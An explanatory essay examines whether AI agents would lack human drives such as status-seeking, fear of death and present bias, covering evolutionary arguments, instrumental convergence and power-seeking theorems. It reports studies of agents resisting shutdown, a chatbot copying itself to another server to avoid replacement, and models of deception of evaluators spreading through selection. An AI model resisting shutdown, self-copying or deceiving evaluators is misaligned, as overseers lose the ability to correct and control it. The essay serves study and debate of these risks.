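# Whether Advanced AI Agents Would Be Free of Human Status-Seeking and Short Planning Horizons

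## The claim, and what it means to have a human drive

Most people care how they rank in the eyes of others, fear death, and give the present more weight than the future. Biologists and psychologists usually explain these traits by natural selection, since ancestors who had them left more descendants. AI agents, computer systems that plan and act with little human supervision, have no such ancestry. Some researchers infer that advanced agents would lack these traits, and that people who fear power-hungry machines are projecting human psychology onto software. Others reply that an agent could come to behave in the same ways for reasons unrelated to evolution. The dispute matters for AI safety because an agent that competed for rank or resisted shutdown would be harder to control.

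The strongest form of the claim separates ability from motive. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence helps an agent reach goals but does not supply them. According to Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, people seek status, safety, food and friendship because these things tended to help their ancestors reproduce. An artificial agent has no such evolutionary history, so it could become far more capable than any human and still want none of them.

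The claim has three parts, and any of them could be true while the others are false. The first is that the agent would have no concern for status, meaning rank in the esteem or deference of others. Nobody can rise in status without someone else ranking lower, whereas an agent could want power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, even if no one else existed. The second is that the agent would not want to survive for its own sake, though it might still avoid shutdown for some other reason. The third is that the agent would be free of present bias, the extra weight on immediate rewards that makes an agent reverse its own earlier choices as a reward draws near. For example, a person with present bias might resolve on Monday to save Friday's pay, then spend it on Friday.

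The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, comes close to this strongest form. He argues that the word "goal" covers two different things: an evolved creature's drives, which hold in every context and serve its self-preservation, and the narrow targets that people program into a digital system. On Boudry's account, genes can have interests because a gene that produces useful behaviour becomes more common in later generations. A language model that deceives a user gains nothing comparable, because its spread does not depend on whether the deception works.

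In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also traces the animal drives for status, dominance and self-preservation to natural selection. He says language models are shaped instead by imitation of human text, rewards for solving tasks, and the approval of users. But he thinks these pressures create urges of their own, such as an urge to guess what a task rewards and collect that reward, or a craving for an upvote from the average user. If he is right, the absence of natural selection changes which drives a model develops but does not guarantee that it will have none.

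### What an AI agent is and what shapes it

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines AI agents as "systems that autonomously plan and act to accomplish complex goals". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used more exact criteria to choose which products to survey. An agent had to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into smaller steps, change things through software tools, and cope with vague instructions. The planning requirement was modest, since three unassisted uses of a tool were enough. A chatbot that suggests flights would fail the test, while a system that compares flights, chooses one and pays for it could pass.

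Staufer and colleagues add that they use words such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, without implying consciousness or human-like intention. "Want" should be read the same way, so an agent wants something if its choices reliably tend towards it.

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the model learns from examples, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections so that it does better. Developers do not write its behaviour by hand.

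In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum posts. Predicting well requires some grasp of human motives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story that a model completed after pre-training alone. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job as vice-president, but David wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. The model has no career of its own, but it has to keep track of a rivalry over rank to continue such a story well.

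Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant. People rate its answers, often by comparing two at a time, and the algorithm makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, and an automatic check scores the attempt. The algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a simplified coding example in which the score for each attempt, or episode, is the number of tests the code passes plus a rating from a second model. Finally, developers test the finished model and decide whether to release it or change the training, which adds a layer of selection outside the training itself.

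### Four explanations of one objection

Suppose an agent orders stock for a warehouse. The manager writes that she will switch it off tonight, and the agent replies that she should leave it running. The reply could suggest that the agent fears death, but at least four explanations fit it, and each predicts different behavior next.

**A final goal.** The agent may want to keep running for its own sake. This is the closest match to the human fear of death, and the only one of the four that the claim about survival strictly denies. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, thinks a system could care about its existence only if it had something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and fall apart without upkeep. A language model doesn't meet this condition, because it stays intact even when it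 produces the wrong words.

Di Paolo's condition makes sense if "caring" means what it means for an animal. But an agent can have a final goal without a body if "final goal" only means something its choices aim at as an end in itself. For example, a programmer can give a simple simulated agent points for every moment it stays on.

The manager can test whether survival is a final goal for the agent by removing every other reason for it to keep running. She tells the agent that the season's orders are complete and that an equally good replacement will start tomorrow. An agent with survival as a final goal would still object. It would also accept worse stock-keeping if that let it run longer.

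The agent may want to keep running only as an instrumental goal, because it cannot order stock once it is off. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of a robot sent out for coffee. The robot has no survival instinct, but it avoids trucks because it cannot deliver the coffee if it is wrecked. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will derive the goal of surviving in this way. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) explains the resistance to deactivation that researchers have seen in recent agents the same way. The general thesis, called instrumental convergence, is that a few instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, serve most final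 goals.

The coffee robot example supports less than it may seem to. Avoiding a truck is part of any competent delivery, but resisting the person who ordered the coffee goes much further. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to Hinton's argument on this ground, arguing that a person sent for coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop the errand.

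If the warehouse agent's goal is instrumental, the promise of a good replacement should end its objection to being switched off. Learning that its orders were spoiling the stock should even lead it to favour the switch-off. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison with pairs of scenarios that keep the decision the same but change whom it would harm. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs. When the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, it resisted in 54%. A wish to survive cannot explain the increase, because the agent was asked to uninstall itself in both cases.

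Outside such comparisons, the two kinds of goal are hard to tell apart. An agent whose final goal has no end point, such as keeping the warehouse stocked forever, always has a further reason to continue. Because both kinds of agent can act in much the same way, Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, measures how tightly the parts of an agent's internal state depend on each other. His hypothesis is that they do so more tightly when continuing is the agent's final goal. The method classified the agents correctly every time, but they moved around a simple grid and the experimenter already knew their objectives, which nobody knows for a large language model.

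**An imitated disposition.** The agent may object because such characters object in the text it learned from. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a model given human-like dialogue can play a character with a survival instinct without having one itself. Anthropic researchers found some direct evidence in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), where they estimated which training passages had most affected particular answers. The passages behind an early assistant's objection to shutdown were mostly science fiction about lifelike machines, many of which wanted to survive. In one case the source appeared to be a passage about a person's struggle to stay alive.

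Researchers can test for imitation by changing the text a model is trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small language model that differed only in what their training text said about AI. Each version then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, with temptations such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The version trained on ordinary text chose badly 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI cut this to 31%, and adding stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems cut it to 9%. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it to 51%.

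That is good evidence that imitation is one cause, at least of a model's answers on a multiple-choice test. Imitation could also explain some of the 31% that remains, because the filter removed talk of AI but left the rest of human writing, including everything people have written about not wanting to die.

**Reward or selection may have favoured the tendency.** This explanation doesn't require the agent to have a goal or to copy anyone. Suppose that unfinished orders earned nothing during training. Attempts that stopped early would have scored badly, so the algorithm would have strengthened any habit that kept an attempt going, including talking managers out of switching the agent off. It would have done so even if nothing in the agent represented survival. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how "cognitive patterns", computations inside a model that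 affect what it does, gain influence when the behaviour they cause earns reward.

Marks and colleagues describe a subtler possibility, in which a model trained to hold users' attention learns to switch between characters until one keeps the user engaged. The system as a whole would be aiming to keep the user there, even though none of the characters would be.

A useful experiment here would be to retrain the same earlier model without the scoring advantage for long runs. If the scoring produced the objection, the new version should not object. Rewarding the agent for complying would prove much less, because that training could suppress an objection whatever its cause. A habit should also be less consistent than a goal. It may appear in situations similar to training and fail in unfamiliar ones, where an agent with a goal would look for another way to reach it.

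The four explanations are compatible. "Final" and "instrumental" describe the part a goal plays in an agent's choices, while imitation and reward describe where a tendency came from. Natural selection favoured status-seeking in humans, for example, and many people want esteem for its own sake. Training could in principle lead an agent to want it for its own sake too. Human ratings may also strengthen tendencies that a model first acquired through imitation. Shanahan and colleagues cite experiments in which some training on human feedback made models express more desire for self-preservation.

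An instrumental goal can also become a final one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers an agent that seeks reward only as a means to some distant end. All it has to do in training is get reward, so the link to the distant end may disappear and leave reward as an end in itself. Good behaviour in training cannot show whether this has happened. A companion piece, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, notes that an agent seeking reward, one seeking long-term power and one with a suitable set of narrow habits would all behave the same way in training.

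### Three meanings of "short horizon"

The part of the claim about time can also be confusing, because people call an agent short-sighted for three unrelated reasons. The agent may value later outcomes less, be unable to plan far ahead, or have an objective that ends soon.

A program could manage a forest indefinitely and accurately simulate a century of tree growth, but value each year's timber at half as much as the previous year's. Researchers call that multiplier, here 0.5, a discount factor. Timber ten years away would count for about a thousandth as much as the same timber today, so the program would fell nearly everything at once, even though it could predict the bare hillside that would follow.

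Another program might value all years equally and have charge of the forest indefinitely, but be able to work out the effects of its actions only two weeks ahead. It would lose the forest to a slow-spreading beetle it didn't foresee. Its short planning horizon comes from a lack of ability rather than from its preferences.

A third program can plan for a century and does not discount the future, but it is told to deliver as much timber as possible by 30 September. It leaves the hillside bare because nothing after the deadline counts towards its objective. Developers create objectives like this whenever they score a model one episode at a time and ignore what follows. Choosing or training for near-term reward in this way is called myopic optimisation.

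Present bias belongs with the first of these programs, and is a narrower trait than a low discount factor. A program that halves the value of an outcome for each year of delay always makes the same trade-off between two given years. A present-biased program would plan in January to spare the oldest trees in June, then fell them when June came.

We can therefore infer little about one kind of short-sightedness from evidence about another. Boudry's word "myopic" describes the objectives of digital systems, and a system with a short-term objective may still plan very well. Training on a short-term objective also does not guarantee an agent that cares only about the near future, because an agent with a long-term aim could score well in every episode in order to reach deployment.

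### Two mistakes about motives

Human-sounding words do not show that a machine has human motives. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described itself as a person when asked why humans crave sugar, writing about "our ancestors" and "our biology". The model has no ancestors, and if it wrote that it did not want to die, that sentence alone would be no better evidence that it had that desire. Mitchell thinks that fluent language misleads people. She told Quanta Magazine that no one worries that Sora, a system for generating video, is secretly trying to avoid being turned off.

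Actions can mislead as well. In a 2025 lecture, Hinton described a chatbot that had copied itself to another server when it learned it would be replaced, and he concluded that it did not want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine checked transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and found that the testers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. Given those orders, the copying looks more like a means to the assigned goal than a sign of a wish to live. Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.

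The opposite mistake is to rule the behaviour out because the agent is a machine. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich set out the argument that attributing a hunger for power to AI is anthropomorphism, or "biomorphism". They mention instrumental convergence as a reply but leave it outside the scope of their paper. An argument about what agents will do has to address that reply. Showing that evolution gave an agent no drives rules out only one origin of the behaviour. The agent may still resist shutdown to finish a task, because it learned to from stories, or because resistance scored well in training.

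Boudry concedes that a system that mimics deceptive people can be worrying. Mitchell goes further and warns that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it were only playing a role. That is a good reason to define self-preservation by behavior, as Zhang and colleagues do. They count an agent as self-preserving if it acts to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and they make no claim about its intent.

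Comparisons with humans are still useful. Marks and colleagues argue that an assistant's behaviour largely follows from the character the model has learned to play, and that people can often predict what a character will do from its personality and aims. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character accounts for, and they think the comparison could become less reliable as developers do more post-training.

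## The argument that AI never evolved

In 2019 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, set out the evolutionary argument in Scientific American. They wrote that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Primates are prone to this mistake, they think, because intelligence helped our ancestors to win rank and to reproduce. Their reasoning has four steps:

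1. Animals have drives to survive and to dominate because natural selection gave them these drives.
2. Intelligence supplies the means to reach goals, but not the goals.
3. AI systems have not been through natural selection.
4. Therefore AI systems have no drive to survive or to dominate, however intelligent they become.

Most of their evidence concerns step 2 and comes from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans mostly live alone. The females do not seek dominance, and males occasionally fight over them. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence. They add, without giving figures, that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

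The comparison between the sexes is useful because, if male and female elephants are about equally intelligent, intelligence can't be what makes the males fight. But all these animals evolved, so they can't show how a mind that didn't evolve would behave. They are also evidence only about dominance, since a female elephant that never competes for rank will still defend her life. And testosterone explains only how a male comes to fight. Fighting benefits males because winners mate and losers don't. An artificial agent has no testosterone, but it could still face a contest that only one side can win, and the elephants are little evidence of how it would behave then.

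Step 2 is hard to dispute, and people who fear a takeover can accept it. But it supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because if intelligence doesn't supply goals, it doesn't supply harmless ones either. A great deal depends on what goals a system picks up from its developers and its training. LeCun and Zador write that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", which assumes that developers can set goals reliably. Step 2 is also compatible with instrumental convergence.

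Step 1 is true of animals, but LeCun and Zador's conclusion requires the stronger claim that *only* natural selection produces such drives. A trait that evolved in animals can also be designed, as flight was in aeroplanes. LeCun and Zador cite the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction, which forbids a robot to harm a human. Asimov's Third Law requires a robot to protect its own existence. Boudry, writing for Human Progress, advises designers to reject the Third Law, because following it would mean deliberately giving robots a drive for self-preservation.

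In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry therefore accepts two possible sources for such a drive, direct programming and thousands of generations of blind selection. The experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that a model could also acquire one by imitating its training text, though Boudry would probably reply that such a model is only continuing a story.

The argument's conclusion applies only to final goals. A system that never evolved has no inherited reason to want survival or rank for their own sake, and more intelligence will not give it one. It could still want either as an instrumental goal.

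Later versions of the argument have a similar limit. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted by Human Progress, denies that intelligent agents must become "ruthless conquistadors" and offers women as an example of an advanced intelligence that evolved without this defect. Boudry likes the line, but admits in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and resist attempts to change their goals. Elsewhere, Boudry quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who sees no reason why a superintelligent AI would do anything except wait for input. That fairly describes a chatbot between questions, but an agent working on a month-long assignment already has its input.

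*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) replaces step 3. It accepts that AI undergoes selection but argues that people select it for being useful, which makes it submissive or even sycophantic. Its case for reassurance depends on the kind of selection AI undergoes, whereas LeCun and Zador relied on there being none.

### Do AI systems undergo natural selection?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection can act on AI systems. Natural selection does not require genes or bodies. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, which Boudry and Friederich quote in *The Selfish Machine*. Individuals must differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Those differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce in a given environment (differential fitness). Parents that contribute more to future generations must tend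 to have offspring that also contribute more (heredity).

Boudry's shorter summary of *The Selfish Machine* shows how a competitive market could meet all three conditions. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini differ from one another, which provides variation. GPT-2 led to GPT-3 and then GPT-3.5, so there are lines of descent. Companies with the best systems pull ahead of the others, which gives differential fitness. "Reproduction" here means that people copy, build on or imitate a system.

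Meeting the conditions does not by itself make anything selfish. Hendrycks also argues that selection favours traits that help a system spread, and that harm to others counts against a trait only if it slows the spread. Suppose two firms sell agents that run payrolls. A customer can remove the first agent in an afternoon, but the second has become embedded in so many of the customer's systems that removing it would stop people's wages. After ten years, there will probably be more copies of the second, even if the first did the job equally well. This can happen without anyone intending it or the agent wanting to survive.

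On this view, competition should make matters worse, because companies and governments that hand more decisions to AI will beat those that hold back, and an agent with looser rules has more ways to win. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, Hendrycks expects the winning agents to "tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". Evolution produces altruism mainly between relatives and between animals that can repay each other. Hendrycks doubts that either kind would protect people, because we are not related to AI systems and would have little to offer one that surpassed us at everything.

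### Domesticated or feral

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from having puppies. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in a broad sense to show that AI undergoes it, but in a narrower sense to predict selfish results. The narrower sense is blind selection, in which nobody does the choosing.

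Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. AI development is far from the standard case. An animal inherits its genes from its parents, whereas AI companies borrow from competitors and from openly published models, which tangles the lines of descent and weakens selection. Genetic mutations are mostly small and random, but engineers can redesign much of a system at once with some idea of the effect. The most important difference, in Boudry and Friederich's view, is that people decide which versions continue.

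Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated by the same test, because GPT-4 did not compete in the wild and produce GPT-5 on its own. Boudry adds in his summary of *The Selfish Machine* that when a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his spouse, the company rushes to update it.

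Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry also notes that sheep and pigs still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding, because breeders have only partly overwritten what the animals inherited from wild ancestors. AI systems have no wild ancestors, but language models learn from the writing of people who fear death and compete for rank, so their developers may have similar tendencies to breed out.

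Boudry and Friederich use aviation to argue that competition need not make a technology dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators insist on it. Security failures exposed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since a plane crash is public, while a customer may never find out that an AI agent misled them. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that engineers understand aircraft far better than they understand neural networks, and that regulators will struggle to list in advance all the ways a technology as general as AI could fail.

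Boudry and Friederich also concede that they would expect AI systems to strive for dominance and resist being switched off if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They call this "going feral". Boudry now finds it plausible that some systems will go feral, by accident or because someone releases them, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Attempts to wipe out such a population would favour the copies hardest to find, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

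Boudry does not expect this to end in catastrophe. He compares feral AI to computer viruses, which defenders have kept in check for decades, and he expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down the escaped ones. But his paper with Friederich lists most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because they do not mutate. Success in containing them is therefore weak evidence that defenders could contain AI that adapts.

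### Which facts would settle it

The disagreement becomes clearer with an equation. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews the Price equation, which gives the change in the average value of any trait from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) + \operatorname{E}\left[\frac{f}{\bar f}\,(z' - z)\right]$$

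Let $z$ be 1 for a system that resists being switched off and 0 for one that doesn't. A system's fitness, $f$, is its number of successors, and $\bar f$ is the average fitness. The average value of the trait among a system's successors is $z'$. The first term measures whether systems with the trait have more successors than others. The second measures how the trait changes between a system and its successors.

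Suppose 50 of 100 agents resist. If each resister has three successors and each of the others has one, 150 of the next 200 agents will come from resisters, and the share that resists will rise from 50% to 75%. If developers then retrain the new agents and remove the resistance from a third of those 150, the share will drop back to 50%, because the retraining cancels the effect of the resisters' extra successors.

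Hendrycks expects the first term to be positive for selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich expect it to be negative because people prefer docile systems, and they expect redesign to lower the second term as well. Lewontin's conditions cannot settle this disagreement because they hold whatever the sign of either term. The answer depends on who decides which systems spread, what those people reward, and whether they can see the traits they want to remove.

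In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued that the first of these facts is changing. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, they warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" settings, in which people choose what reproduces, from "ecosystem" settings, in which nobody does. In Tierra, an older ecosystem experiment, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time inside a sealed computer environment, and parasites evolved among them.

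Their main example of a recent system edging towards an ecosystem is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Boudry replies that the tests are standard sets of programming problems that people chose, and that an agent's score on them largely determines whether it has successors. He seems to be right about this case, because the machine produces variants automatically but people still set the standard they have to meet.

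Müller and his co-authors have a better case with open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and modify. They argue that a company may select for docility while the people who adapt its model select for engagement, for attacking computer systems or for getting past filters. Boudry answers that this is still selective breeding, even with many breeders. Thousands of farmers with different tastes produced the crops of the Middle Ages, and this variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will end up with the same selfish character. If a criminal breeds a harmful AI, the harm comes from the criminal's purposes, not from blind evolution.

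That answer addresses who is to blame, not which traits AI systems will have. An agent that a criminal has bred to evade filters is hard for everyone else to control, even if the criminal intended it to be. Boudry's division also leaves out "unconscious selection", which Darwin described and Boudry and Friederich mention in passing. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they happen to favour and change the breed without planning to. A company does something similar when it keeps whichever assistant holds its customers longest. If customers stay with an assistant because it talks them out of leaving, the company will end up with more assistants of that kind, even if nobody there wanted them.

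The second term of the equation depends on what developers can detect. Müller and his co-authors object that evaluators will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour. Boudry grants this, but says the same was true of all breeding until recently, and people bred good dogs without knowing any genetics. He also cites newer models' better scores on alignment tests as evidence that domestication is working. But scores would also rise if developers were removing only the bad tendencies that the tests catch.

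An advanced AI system, unlike a dog, might know what its breeder is looking for. Boudry and Friederich consider a system that hides its selfishness to avoid being weeded out. They object that this explanation is circular, because the system would have to be selfish already. Harris shows how deception could spread without that assumption. In his model, AI systems design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each one gets. Fitness does not have to rise, because a program may design a worse successor, which may design an even worse one. But if fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of faithful copies, the population concentrates on the highest fitness it can reach.

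In Harris's model, selection favours both real usefulness and success at deceiving human evaluators if fitness is the sum of the two. Deception spreads because it gains programs computing power, so no program needs a motive to deceive. Harris suggests allocating that power by objective performance on well-defined tasks, so that there are no evaluators to fool. His model leaves out communication between AI systems and any adjustment of their designs to what people do. It is good evidence that the mechanism could work, but it does not estimate how strong the effect would be, and deceiving an evaluator is very different from wanting to survive or dominate.

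Müller and his co-authors also worry that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the trait that gives people their control over animals, whereas farmers select for traits such as milk or fur, which have little effect on that control. Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to manage. But a chess program can only move pieces on a board. Harris notes that AI systems already play a substantial and growing part in designing their successors, which means they may influence their own selection in a way no chess program or sheep has. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI system redesigning itself would also select with foresight rather than blindly. That is true, but the foresight would be the AI system's, and people could no longer count on it to select for docility.

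For the models that large companies train and release, Boudry and Friederich have the stronger argument so far, because people decide which of these systems get successors and try to remove the disobedience they find. Hendrycks's prediction is more credible where evaluators are easy to fool, where the systems that sell best also happen to be hard to remove, or where systems can copy themselves. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note that Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution is dangerous and disputes only how close it is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious harm. Boudry objects that this principle ignores the benefits people lose when they hold a technology back.

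Measurement would help more than either appeal. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would cover both a model's abilities and the whole system around it. For the payroll agents, assessors could record which versions customers keep and whether those are harder to remove than the versions they drop.

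## Self-preservation and power as means to other goals

The dispute over natural selection is about where an agent might get a drive to survive. The argument from instrumental convergence does not depend on such a drive, since the warehouse agent may want to stay switched on only so that it can keep ordering stock.

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used this argument to challenge the assumption that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to share several "drives". Such a system would study and improve its own workings, since a better version of itself would achieve more. It would express its goals as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how well it meets those goals. It would also protect that function from changes and itself from harm. In *Rational agents have universal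 drives* (2013), he argued that most goals require physical resources or computing power, and that more of either usually allows a better outcome.

By "drives" Omohundro means instrumental tendencies that will appear unless designers counteract them, not the evolved kind that Boudry denies to machines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which is close to LeCun and Zador's point that intelligence does not supply goals. In the instrumental convergence thesis, quoted in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Bostrom claims that certain instrumental values would improve an agent's chances of reaching its goal across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that these values are "likely to be pursued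 by many intelligent agents". He lists self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from a world without people, it would turn on them at once, even though its goal had not changed.

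### One outcome against many

A small example shows why staying on could suit so many goals. Suppose shutdown leads to a single outcome, while an agent that stays on can bring about any one of $n$ other outcomes. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw a utility for each of the $n+1$ outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Shutdown is the favourite with probability $1/(n+1)$, so the best outcome requires staying on with probability

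$$P(\text{stay on}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With one other outcome, the probability that an agent prefers to stay on is 50%. With three it is 75%, and with 99 it is 99%. Most of these agents want something they can't get while they are off, though none of them values being on for its own sake.

The result depends on the agent being able to choose later. If staying on led to one of the $n$ outcomes at random, the agent would compare shutdown with the average value of those outcomes instead of the highest, and for any symmetric distribution it would prefer shutdown half the time. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow proves more generally that in a one-off decision, random desires are as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse. He also describes a game similar to the small example. Each day an agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. On the first day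 it will probably wait, because to stop it would have to prefer that day's prize to every later one.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a far more general result in 2021, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their agent moves step by step among a finite set of states and collects a reward $R(s)$ in each state $s$ it visits. A discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. The agent always follows the best policy, meaning the best rule for which move to make in each state. In Thorstad's presentation, the power that a state gives the agent is

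$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\operatorname{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that the best policy would collect from $s$ under the reward function $R$, and $\operatorname{E}_R$ averages over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the present state's reward, because power should concern the future. The fraction in front keeps the quantity bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the agent's average ability to get whatever it might want, which need not involve authority over anyone.

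"Most reward functions" also has a special meaning. Turner and colleagues start from any beliefs about the rewards and consider every way of shuffling them among the states. A claim holds for most reward functions if at least as many shuffles support it as support its opposite. It may not hold for most of the goals that developers are likely to give an agent. In the small example with $n=3$, there are 24 ways to assign the utilities 10, 6, 4 and 1 to the four outcomes. Six give the 10 to shutdown, and the other 18 favour staying on.

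Turner and colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, a state gives at least as much power as another if it offers at least the same options. Options count as the same if relabelling the states would make them match. They also proved that the best policy tends to lead towards the larger set of options, provided that the agent can't reach either set by some other move. In their illustration, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down. Inside a room it can keep moving between states, but once shut down it stays shut down. For most reward functions, either room is at least as good as shutdown, whatever the discount factor $\gamma$. Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjectured that agents with $\gamma$ close to 1 would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

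Thorstad objects that the result depends on modelling shutdown as a state that leads to no others. He replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more options than either room, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. One response is to accept this, in which case developers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. The other is that a sophisticated agent would see these states as much the same, which would mean that the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would do.

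The second response seems right. Two outcomes should count separately only if they differ in how well they meet the agent's goal. If the goal is about the outside world, such as keeping a warehouse well stocked, many of the outcomes the agent could cause while running differ in this way, but hardly any of its dreams do. Counted like this, staying on again gives the agent more outcomes. But that result depends on an assumption about the agent's goal, and the theorem was supposed to work without such assumptions.

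Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an agent's values among its options reveals much about its real values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could have those values reversed, but he does not think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would create many more shuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, an agent trained to accept shutdown may not have come close to resisting it.

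This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, because the theorem does not model training. But the basic argument does not depend on random goals. Developers know roughly what they have asked a warehouse agent to do, so they can consider directly whether staying switched on would help it do that.

### Comparing options by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a version of the thesis that assumes less about rewards and environments. His agent faces a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and this set of probabilities is called a lottery. An agent's power is the range of lotteries it can choose from. For example, an agent that can pick either of two outcomes or toss a coin between them has more power than one that can only toss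 the coin.

Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He treats its utilities as random, assuming only that they favour no outcome in advance, that no pattern is impossible, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. If one option offers every lottery that another offers and some more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set, though it might have no use for the extra lotteries. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it, because it can always move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set.

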